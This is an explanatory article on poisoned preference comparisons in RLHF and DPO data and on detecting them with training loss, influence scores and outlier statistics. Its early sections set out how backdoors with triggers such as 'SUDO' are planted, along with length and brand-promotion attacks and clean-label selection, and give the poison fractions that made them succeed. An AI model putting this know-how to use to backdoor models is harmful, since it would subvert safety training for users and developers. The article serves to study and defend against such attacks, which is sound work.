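# Detecting poisoned comparisons in preference data with loss, influence scores and outlier statistics

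## What is a poisoned comparison, and how does it reach a model?

A comparison, also called a preference pair, is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of comparisons, partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Training then shifts the model towards answers like the chosen ones. A poisoned comparison is one that an attacker altered, added or selected to change how the trained model behaves. The behaviour may be dangerous, such as obeying any harmful request that contains a secret word, or merely profitable, such as praising one brand of soft drink.

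### From a comparison to a trained model

Several of the attacks below use a dataset from Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers wrote a message to a model, read two replies and picked one. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad replies and picked the more harmful of the two. The core dataset holds 44,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 42,000 about harmlessness. Anthropic spot-checked the workers' writing but did not filter workers by the quality of their labels. Anthropic researchers later agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

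Some projects have since tightened their practice. To build a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had two different models answer each prompt and asked three to five people to judge each pair of answers. They kept the three judgments that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. A single annotator who flips labels would usually be outvoted. But this protects only the annotation step. Anyone can download the dataset and train on it, and a developer who takes comparisons from elsewhere seldom knows who has handled them. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) treats this gap as the opening for an attack. The attacker could be an annotator, a contributor of prompts, or whoever republishes the file.

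Training needs a rule that turns "this one is better" into numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

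Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward model is a neural network that learns such scores from comparisons. The score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one is the margin, $m$, and training lowers the preference loss

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m)$$

averaged over the dataset. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.3. The margin is 1.2, the model puts the probability of the label at $\sigma(1.2) \approx 0.77$, and the loss is about 0.26. Now let an attacker swap the two labels. The margin becomes −1.2, the probability falls to 0.23, and the loss rises to about 1.46. The increase is exactly 1.2, the size of the original margin, and this holds for every comparison: a flip costs a lot of loss where the model had a firm opinion and almost none where it was close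 to indifferent.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then grades the language model's own answers. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to raise those grades while keeping it close to its starting version. Poisoned comparisons affect the language model only through the grades.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the same goal, high reward with a penalty on drift, and used the fact that its best solution has a known form:

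$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In this formula $\pi$ is the trained language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, so it is infeasible to compute, but it cancels out of the margin because it depends only on the prompt, which both responses share. The remaining term, $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the implicit reward, which measures how much more probable training has made a response, on a log scale. DPO puts the margin between two implicit rewards into the same preference loss and trains the language model on it directly. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training has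 raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 8 and lowered that of the rejected one by 4, the margin is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, the same as in the example above.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed that DPO weights each comparison's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, which is large when the model's ordering of the two responses contradicts the label. In the example, the honest label has a weight of 0.23 and the flipped one 0.77, more than three times as much. DPO starts with $\pi$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so at first every margin is zero and every label, honest or flipped, has a weight of 0.5. A flipped label gets more weight than the honest one would only after the model has learned from other comparisons to favour the correct response.

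### Four kinds of poison

Attackers differ in which parts of a comparison they control. The most restricted can only flip labels. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), for example, the dataset is fixed and the attacker cannot generate new pairs. Flips are still useful to an attacker who chooses them well. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) wanted to make a model give longer answers, since providers charge by length. From an open safety dataset, they listed the comparisons in which the rejected response was longer. They kept those with a small margin under a clean reward model, where a flip changes the loss least, and flipped the ones with the greatest difference in length, up to 5% of the data. After reinforcement learning, the poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of test prompts, compared with 57% when they picked the flips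 at random from the same list. The reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell from 69.9% to 69.0%.

An attacker who can also edit the prompt can make the behaviour conditional on a trigger, a word or feature that will later switch the behaviour on. The attacker adds the trigger to some prompts and flips the label only on those comparisons. In the standard example, a harmful request ends in "SUDO" and the harmful answer is marked as chosen. Fu and colleagues instead used an ordinary sentence, "What do you think?", which would not look suspicious to anyone reading the data.

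More control still comes with writing the responses. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, inserted new pairs meant to make a model speak well or badly of a target such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees. They had a language model rewrite good answers so that these mentioned the target in the desired tone, and built three sorts of pair from the results:

- the planted answer beats an answer that the original annotators had rejected;
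- the planted answer beats one that mentions the target in the opposite tone;
- an originally rejected answer beats the one with the opposite tone.

This attack uses no trigger. The researchers added 2,000 poisoned pairs to Anthropic's helpfulness data, making up 4.6% of the dataset, and also put the planted answers into the earlier fine-tuning data. The poisoned reward model preferred a planted answer to the humans' original choice 88% of the time on average, while a clean reward model did so 22% of the time. Both models were 71.8% accurate on ordinary comparisons.

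Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained the language model in three rounds, each time sampling 32 answers per prompt and training on the one that the reward model scored highest. When the desired tone was positive, at least 95% of the final answers to the helpfulness prompts praised the target, for all six targets. Negative campaigns worked less well, and some barely worked at all. The researchers concede that a model that brings Coca Cola into nearly every answer would soon be discovered. More strikingly, the reward model's test score was a poor predictor of how the language model would behave.

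In a clean-label poison, the label is one that an honest annotator would also give. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, showed this with an image generator. They submitted pairs in which annotators would pick the better-looking picture, unaware that faint pixel changes tied it to a hidden concept such as strawberries. The nearest equivalent for text is poison by selection. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, gave a model a hidden instruction, such as to reply in Spanish. For every comparison in an ordinary dataset, they measured how much the instruction favoured the chosen response over the rejected one, then kept the highest-scoring comparisons. Each is only weakly related to the instruction, but the effects add up, and a model trained on the subset answered in Spanish although the dataset contained no Spanish. *Verbalizing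 Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports the same for flattery and misaligned behaviour, in several models trained on the selected data. Aden-Ali and colleagues were studying how data shapes models and did not present this as an attack, but anyone who curates a public dataset could use it as one. Every comparison in such a subset is genuine, so the poison is hard to detect by examining comparisons one at a time.

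### The standard case: Rando and Tramèr's backdoor

Later work most often starts from the attack carried out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). The attacker is an annotator in a pipeline like Anthropic's who writes harmful prompts, gets two replies from a model that has had no safety training, and labels one of them. The attacker cannot write the replies and has no access to the training code. The goal is a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but obeys any of them when the prompt contains the trigger.

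They simulated this attacker on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. In a random subset, they appended "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected replies. They then trained reward models on the resulting data, starting from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested each reward model twice on the same 2,200 or so held-out comparisons, once unchanged and once with "SUDO" added to every prompt. They measured accuracy as the share of comparisons in which the harmless reply got the higher score.

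| Reward model | Poisoned share of training data | Accuracy, ordinary prompts | Accuracy, prompts with "SUDO" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | none | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 7 billion | 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 13 billion | none | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 13 billion | 0.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |

When 0.5% of the training data (212 comparisons) was poisoned, both reward models scored the harmful reply higher more than half the time when the trigger was present. Accuracy on ordinary prompts changed by less than two points, rising for one model and falling for the other, and stayed about as good even when 10% of the training data was poisoned. Other triggers, including a single dollar sign, also worked. Poisoning comparisons at random worked about as well as choosing the ones with the most harmful replies.

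Getting the behaviour from the reward model into the language model was much harder. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO with the poisoned reward models, generated answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model grade the answers after removing the trigger from the prompt. For both sizes of language model, the backdoor appeared only when at least about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. With less poison, a language model could train against a thoroughly corrupted reward model and still refuse. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF tolerates this poison for the same reason it tolerates honest annotator noise.

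Whether a real attacker could poison 5% of the data, which Rando and Tramèr thought might be impractical, depends on how the work is divided. At one stage of Anthropic's collection, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. One such worker could have come close to 5% alone, and two could have passed it.

These results are from 2023 on Llama 2, and the 5% figure in particular may not carry over to other models. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used the same harmlessness data with Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On the smallest Qwen3 model, poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons had no meaningful effect after PPO unless the attacker had also poisoned the earlier supervised fine-tuning data. Rando and Tramèr had left their poison in the fine-tuning data for simplicity, but they wrote that the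 attack works without it, which is hard to reconcile with the later result. The studies' different models and triggers may explain the disagreement, but it does suggest that the 2023 attack worked partly because the model had also seen the poison during fine-tuning. DPO gave less protection than PPO, since with clean fine-tuning data, flipping 2% of the comparisons was enough to make the same small model comply with every harmful test prompt that contained the trigger.

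### Why the data needs examining

A developer who tested Rando and Tramèr's reward model in the ordinary way would have found nothing wrong with it, because ordinary test prompts do not contain the trigger and only the attacker knows which string to add. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in language models trained with DPO. Without the trigger, nearly all the models they poisoned mentioned the planted brand or politician about as often as a clean model did, within three percentage points on average. A good score may even help the attacker by giving developers a reason to adopt the poisoned data. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, designed poisoned training data that also raises benchmark scores. Scores rose in all 30 of their main configurations, which used supervised fine-tuning. In a smaller test with DPO, the benchmark gain remained,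 but the backdoor worked on at most 30% of triggered prompts.

If testing the model does not reveal the poison, a defender has to examine the comparisons. Reading them for harmful content does not work, because a harmlessness dataset deliberately consists largely of harmful requests and bad answers. A detector needs some quantity that differs between poisoned and honest comparisons, and researchers have tried four. Training loss flags a comparison when the model still ranks the rejected response above the chosen one during or after training. An influence score estimates how much a chosen quantity, such as the loss on a validation set, would change if one comparison were given more weight. An outlier score measures how far a comparison lies from most of the data in some feature space. A held-out reward model, trained on other comparisons, flags a label when it scores the rejected response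 clearly higher than the chosen one.

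## How should a detector be judged when poison is rare and honest labels are noisy?

Each of these four quantities gives every comparison a number, and a detector flags the comparisons whose number passes some threshold. Take Rando and Tramèr's 0.5% attack, with 212 poisoned comparisons in a training set of 42,537, and imagine a detector that catches 80% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Those rates sound respectable. In counts they look like this:

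| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 170 | 42 | 212 |
| Unpoisoned | 2,116 | 40,209 | 42,325 |
| Total | 2,286 | 40,251 | 42,537 |

The detection rate is the share of poisoned comparisons that the detector flags, 170 out of 212. The false-positive rate is the share of unpoisoned comparisons that it flags, 2,116 out of 42,325. Precision is the share of flagged comparisons that are poisoned, 170 out of 2,286, or about 7%, so a developer who read every flagged comparison would find about 12 unpoisoned ones for each poisoned one.

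Precision is this low because poison is rare. If $q$ is the poisoned share of the data, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{q\,d}{q\,d + (1-q)\,f}$$

With 200 clean comparisons for every poisoned one, the false-positive rate $f$ affects precision far more than the detection rate $d$ does. Raising $d$ from 80% to 100% would lift precision only from 7% to 9%, while cutting $f$ from 5% to 0.5% would lift it to 45%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false-alarm rate likewise limits the performance of software that watches computer networks for break-ins.

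The formula also means that a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the dataset was poisoned. The same detector would have 64% precision if 10% of the dataset were poisoned, and experimenters often plant that much.

### What AUROC leaves out

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned comparison gets a higher score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, so it averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones that flag most of the dataset.

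To see what a given AUROC might mean in practice, suppose that the scores of clean and poisoned comparisons follow two bell curves of equal width, the poisoned one shifted upwards by $s$ standard deviations. The AUROC is then $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$ and the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate is $\Phi(s - 2.33)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below $z$. For the 212 poisons, a 1% false-positive rate (423 clean comparisons flagged) gives:

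| AUROC | Detection rate | Poisons caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 27 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 64 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 106 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 176 | 29% |

Real scores need not follow bell curves, and the result can then be worse. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) studied a related problem, guessing whether a given example was in a model's training data. A simple method that guesses "yes" when the model's loss is low was right 60% of the time on a balanced test. But among the 1% of examples where it was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a 0.1% false-positive rate it detected no training examples. Similarly, in *ImpMIA* (2025), two methods both had an AUROC of about 0.81, but one failed at low false-positive rates.

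Work on preference data has the same problem. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) flipped 6.56% of the labels in 15,000 comparisons to favour longer answers, then searched for the flips with influence scores. The scores reached an AUROC of 0.80, well above the alternatives they tried. To catch 80% of the flips, though, the detector had to flag about 34% of the other comparisons. At those rates, a detector run on Rando and Tramèr's data would flag some 14,200 clean comparisons to catch 170 poisoned ones, a precision of about 1%.

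A low AUROC can mislead too. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical method that identifies 0.1% of its targets with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. Its AUROC is barely above 0.5, but its confident identifications are always correct. A few certain identifications could be more useful to a defender than a long list of suspects, because one confirmed poison can lead to the annotator who submitted it if the developer recorded who labelled what.

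A better main measure is the detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, which *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) describes as popular with antivirus vendors. Even a 1% false-positive rate is lenient here, because it produces 423 false alarms, twice the number of poisons. Precision then cannot exceed 33%, even if the detector catches every poison.

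### Honest mistakes outnumber the poison

So far we have treated the 42,325 unpoisoned comparisons as alike, but some of them have wrong labels because people made honest mistakes. If the rate is 13%, as Min and colleagues found when people rechecked 100 random comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, about 5,500 are mislabelled. A detector that flagged every wrong label and no correct ones would flag these 5,500 along with the 212 poisons. Its precision at finding poison would be about 4%, which is worse than the crude detector in the first table.

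This perfect mistake-finder would have an AUROC of about 0.94. It would rank a poisoned comparison above the 87% of clean ones whose labels are right and tie it with the other 13%, and a tie counts as half. But at a 1% false-positive rate, it could only pick among the wrong labels at random, and would catch about 16 poisoned comparisons. The figure of 212 is also too high, because if the attacker flips labels at random, about 28 of the 212 flips would correct labels that were already wrong.

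Finding wrong labels is therefore a different task from finding an attacker. Random errors and poisoned labels also affect a model very differently. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a small language model with DPO on summaries and dialogue, corrupting 5% to 50% of the labels. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model won more than half the time. Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, needed to poison only 0.5% of the data to reverse a reward model's judgment on triggered prompts. Such a small fraction can be enough because flips tied to one trigger all push the model the same way, whereas scattered mistakes largely cancel out.

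How much the low precision matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged comparisons. If the developer deletes them, losing 5,500 wrong labels does little harm and may improve the model. The main harm is losing correctly labelled comparisons, and those that reflect minority tastes and only look like mistakes. If the developer wants to know whether anyone attacked the dataset, someone has to separate 212 deliberate errors from 5,500 innocent ones, and a detector that finds mistakes more accurately will not help with that.

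### How noisy are honest labels?

The 13% figure comes from 100 comparisons, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 8% to 21%. A higher estimate, that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy, is more widely cited. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025), for example, cites it as a reason to filter preference data.

The estimate comes from a table of rates that Gao and colleagues compiled from other papers, without relabelling any existing dataset. Most of the rows concern AI judges and reward models, with rates between 15% and about 41%. The only row about people gives 19–37% and cites *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In that study, 58 people compared answers from six chatbots. Two people judging the same pair agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, and 63% of the time when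 a tie counted as a third possible answer. The range evidently comes from subtracting those percentages from 100. Gao and colleagues attribute the labels to crowd workers, but the labellers were mostly graduate students, classed as experts in the study.

The human part of the estimate measures how often two people disagree, which differs from how often either of them is wrong. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and each annotator independently misses it with probability $e$. Two annotators then disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability $2e(1-e)$. A disagreement rate of 19% implies an error rate of about 11%. The 37% disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers would imply about 25%, if both groups erred equally often.

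Many comparisons have no single right answer, however. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each comparison. Leaving aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 and 0.39. The researchers then read samples of the disputed comparisons to find out what people had disagreed about, allowing more than one cause for each:

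| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers errors in the chatbots' answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently. It is the closest the table comes to plain labelling mistakes. Most of the other disputes look like differences of taste. This is a problem for a detector that relies on a reward model, because Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favour one response about as strongly when people are split as when they agree. An annotator with a minority taste can then look just like someone who flipped a label.

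Error can be separated from taste statistically when each comparison has several labels. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, asked ten scientists to choose between crystals in 200 pairs, and compared their choices with a numerical score. If each scientist had only made random errors around the score, the formula above (with a separate error rate for each person) would predict how often any two should disagree. Of the 45 pairs of scientists, 44 disagreed less often than predicted. Even allowing for some comparisons being harder than others, the scientists evidently shared a criterion that the score lacked. In the training data, 21% of votes contradicted the score, while the researchers estimated that only about 5% of labels were reversed by mistake. The same test works wherever several people label the same comparisons,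 including comparisons of chatbot answers. It cannot show whether there has been an attack, because colluding annotators would also agree with each other more than random errors would predict.

Some labels don't reflect a real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers to be cooperative or made up a preference on the spot. They suggest asking annotators the same question twice and discounting those who contradict themselves. But removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, so even a filter that seems reasonable can change what a model learns from the data. Checking for consistency also would not expose an attacker who always rewards the same thing. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits labelling error into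 item difficulty, stable annotator tendencies and momentary noise. Such an attacker would show up, if at all, as an annotator with an unusual stable tendency.

### Mistakes that depend on the responses

Annotators' honest mistakes probably cluster on close calls. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 and humans agreed on about 70% of comparisons between chatbots of similar quality, and on nearly all comparisons where one chatbot was much better. The simplest model of annotator noise flips every label with the same probability, which almost certainly spreads errors more evenly than real annotators do.

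Flips are also hardest to find in close calls. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports simulations with 5% or 10% of labels flipped. As the flipped comparisons became more clear-cut, the detection rate rose from 70% to 98%, and precision rose from 83% to 94%. Precision falls as flips become rarer, so with the same detection and false-positive rates but only 0.5% of labels flipped, it would range from about 23% to 50%.

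Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, built a training method, FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), around the idea that some comparisons are likelier to be flipped than others. It gives each comparison its own flip probability $\varepsilon$, which a small logistic model predicts from three features:

- the length of the responses;
- their perplexity, a measure of how improbable the language model finds the text;
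- the size of the margin between their implicit rewards.

If $p = \sigma(m)$ is the model's probability that the recorded label is right, the probability of seeing that label after a possible flip is $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. FA-DPO minimises minus the log of this quantity. The effect is to multiply the weight that DPO would give the comparison, $1-p$, by

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon}$$

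When $\varepsilon = 0$, this factor is 1 and the method is ordinary DPO. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it is zero and the comparison drops out of training. Above 0.5, it is negative and the model learns the opposite of the label. In the earlier example, a flipped label with $p = 0.23$ had a weight of 0.77 under DPO. If FA-DPO estimated its flip probability at 0.3, the weight would fall to about 0.18.

When 40% of the labels were flipped, a model with 8 billion parameters ranked 65% of clean test comparisons correctly after training with ordinary DPO, and 79% with FA-DPO. Xu and colleagues made these flips artificially, by scoring comparisons with a random logistic model of the same family of features and flipping every one above a cut-off. The experiment therefore shows that a method can learn feature-dependent flips where they exist, but not how often human annotators make them.

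Results on data without added flips are more suggestive. On one such dataset, FA-DPO raised a smaller model's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but a method that assumes the same flip rate for every comparison reached 70.1%, so part of the gain doesn't come from using features. Zhang and colleagues' finding that length figures in around 40% of disputes is still the best evidence that it matters to real annotators. Such disputes help hide attacks that favor longer answers, like the one by Wang, Wu and colleagues, because each poisoned label could pass for the choice of someone who likes detail.

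### Where a threshold comes from

To hold false positives at 1%, a defender can score a set of comparisons known to be clean and put the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. The set has to be fairly large, because with 1,000 comparisons only ten score above the threshold, and the true false-positive rate could by chance be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. On the 42,325 unpoisoned comparisons, that would mean roughly 200 to 700 false alarms.

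Researchers often choose the threshold using the same labelled data on which they test the detector. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) argues that this assumes the right threshold is known in advance, and proposes lowering a detector's score when its actual false-positive rate exceeds the target. An actual rate of 0.11% is slightly above a target of 0.1% but eleven times a target of 0.01%.

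A developer with a suspect dataset may have no clean comparisons. A random sample of the dataset contains poison at the same rate as the rest. Experts can correct the labels in the sample, but any clean-label poison would remain. Keeping only comparisons on which several annotators agreed would remove many bad labels but leave mostly easy cases. A threshold set on easy cases will flag too many hard ones.

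Data from another source may not match the dataset being checked. When Min and colleagues replaced their hand-picked reference set with comparisons from HelpSteer2, their detector's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.62. They used the reference set to compute scores, not to set a threshold, but a threshold chosen on another dataset carries the same risk.

The usual way to avoid needing clean data is to rank the comparisons and drop a fixed share of them. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tried this with influence scores on a small summarisation dataset. Their best result, a 1.5% gain in accuracy after dropping 10% of the data, was not statistically significant. Dropping a fixed share removes just as much from an honest dataset as from a poisoned one. If 10% of Rando and Tramèr's comparisons were dropped, about 4,250 would be lost, of which at most 212 would be poisoned.

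### Does the attack still work?

The detection rate is the share of poisons caught, but a defender cares about whether the planted behaviour survives, and the number of poisons needed for that varies greatly. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 5% of the 42,537 comparisons, and a developer deletes everything flagged by the detector in the first table, which catches 80% of poison at a 5% false-positive rate. About 425 poisons remain, 1.1% of what is left. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, that was too little to get the backdoor through PPO into the language model, but more than twice the amount needed to corrupt the reward model. If the attacker had started with 10%, about 2.3% would remain, slightly more than the 2% that Sanderson and colleagues flipped to plant a backdoor through DPO. With the same 80% detection rate, the defence can therefore succeed or fail depending on how much poison there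 was and how the developer trains.

This arithmetic assumes that a poison that survives filtering is as effective as the average one, which may not be true. A filter removes the most conspicuous poisons. The rest could be weaker, if the traits that make a poison conspicuous also make it effective, or they could be just as strong. Rando and Tramèr found that random poisons worked about as well as hand-picked ones, which hints that effectiveness does not vary much in their attack, but they did not test the poisons that remain after filtering.

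The direct test of a detector is to train a new model on the filtered data, then measure how often the trigger still works and how well the model handles ordinary prompts. Training a second model after removing the same number of comparisons at random shows how much of any change comes from the detector's choices rather than from having less data. The test requires knowing the trigger, so a developer facing a real attack has to rely on results from researchers who planted the poison themselves. A paper that reports only how many poisons its detector caught omits what the developer most needs to know, which is how often the trigger still works after filtering.

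## Do poisoned comparisons have a high training loss?

Training already computes a loss for every comparison, so loss takes the least extra computation of the four quantities. A developer can train on the suspect data, sort the comparisons by loss and distrust the ones with the highest loss. This works fairly well for labels flipped at random but badly for flips tied to a trigger, because a model that has learned the trigger predicts the attacker's labels, which gives those comparisons a low loss.

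### Why random flips keep a high loss

The method assumes that if a model fits an example easily, the label is probably right. This small-loss principle comes from work on image classifiers, which first learn the patterns that many examples share and memorise the exceptions later. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) relabelled 40% of the training images in a standard ten-class dataset, giving each the label of the next class on the list. An ordinary network's accuracy on clean test images peaked at 83% during training, then fell to 56% by the end, when it had memorised many of the wrong labels.

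Language models seem to behave similarly. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) flipped 20% of the labels in a dataset of summaries and trained a model on it with DPO. The model's summaries beat the reference summaries 57% of the time after one epoch (one pass through the data) and 49% after three.

Gui and colleagues also proved when the principle should hold. Their theorem covers any number of classes, but it is simple to state for comparisons, which have only two possible labels. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that each label is wrong with the same probability $\eta$. The model that minimises the average loss then gives the right answer a probability of $1-\eta$. A correct label has a loss of $-\log(1-\eta)$ and a flipped one has a loss of $-\log \eta$, so correct labels have the lower loss as long as $\eta$ is below one half. With 20% of labels flipped,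 the loss is 0.22 for a correct label and 1.61 for a flipped one.

No real model reaches this ideal, but under the theorem the two losses keep their order if each of the model's probabilities is within $(1-2\eta)/2$ of the ideal one. That allows an error of 30 percentage points when 20% of the labels are wrong, and 10 points when 40% are.

Close calls use up most of this slack. Liang and colleagues analysed DPO without assuming that each comparison has one right answer. If a share $P$ of people would pick the better response, the permitted error shrinks to

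$$\frac{1-2\eta}{2}\,(2P-1)$$

for two comparisons that are equally close. With 30% of labels flipped and $P$ at 60%, the model has to be within 4 points of the ideal, compared with 20 points for clear-cut comparisons. Even the ideal model would give a correct label a probability of 54% and a flipped one 46%, so their losses would be 0.62 and 0.78. A model halfway through training could easily get these in the wrong order.

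### Filtering by loss

The basic filter has four steps:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset.
2. Compute the loss of each comparison under that model.
3. Rank the comparisons and drop the share with the highest loss, say 10%.
4. Train a new model on the rest.

Its weakness is that the model in step 1 was trained on the labels it is supposed to detect, and may have memorised them by the end of training.

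ROPO (robust preference optimization), the method that Liang and colleagues propose, therefore filters midway through training. It alternates between training the model and dropping the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss. It also adds a second term, $\sigma(-m)$, to the usual preference loss so that the model memorises less. In the main experiments, this term has 14 times the weight of the usual loss. Under DPO, the weight of a comparison's gradient rises towards 1 as the model gives the label a lower probability of being right. Under ROPO, the weight peaks when that probability is near 50% and then falls to about 0.25 as the probability approaches zero. A label with a 5% probability of being right gets a weight of 0.95 from DPO and 0.40 from ROPO. ROPO therefore fits the model less closely to labels that it rates as unlikely, and their loss stays high.

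On the summaries, flipped comparisons made up about 60% of the fifth of comparisons with the highest ROPO loss, but only about 34% of the fifth with the highest DPO loss. DPO's losses for flipped and unflipped comparisons looked similar, and the gap between them narrowed from the first epoch to the second.

Changing the loss helped more than filtering in Liang and colleagues' results, although they call filtering the most effective part of their method. On a dialogue dataset with 40% of labels flipped, changing the loss raised a model's win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and filtering then added 1.7 points. ROPO also replaces the comparisons it drops so that it doesn't lose their prompts, which could be risky on poisoned data. It samples new answers from the model and builds comparisons in which one of the two original responses beats a new answer. If the dropped comparison was a poison, its harmful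 response can therefore return as the chosen one.

Another way to keep a model from reinforcing its own mistakes is to have a second model select its training data. In co-teaching, a method from 2018, two networks train side by side. Each selects the examples in a batch on which its own loss is lowest, and the other trains only on those. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) adapted this to reward models for language. It also put the comparisons with the largest margins first in each epoch, so that the two models would progress at the same pace. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) arranged three reward models in a ring, each selecting data for the next. These models scored short clips of a robot arm instead of text.

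These experiments are easy to compare because in each case the researchers flipped 40% of the labels and the filter kept 60% of the data. A random selection would have been 60% correct.

| Data | Who chose the data | Correct labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Two networks, each for the other | 81% |
| Images | One network, by its average loss over all epochs | 85% |
| Clips of a robot arm | Three reward models in a ring | about 80% |
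| Text | One reward model | 85% |
| Text | Two reward models, each for the other | 89% |

The image results come from Gui and colleagues, who averaged each example's loss over training because it fluctuated a lot between epochs. With that change, a single network did slightly better than a co-teaching pair. The text results follow from a finding by Zhang, Jing and colleagues. Of the 40% of comparisons with the highest loss, 78% had flipped labels when an ordinary reward model computed the loss, and 83% did when their pair of models computed it.

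So random flips do have a high loss, and even a single model's ranking recovers most of them. It is less clear whether a model should filter its own data during training. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a text model that did so scored 67.6%, while a model that trained on everything scored 71.5% and the pair scored 74.4%. In the robot experiments, a self-filtering model also did worse than the ring, but better than a model with no filter.

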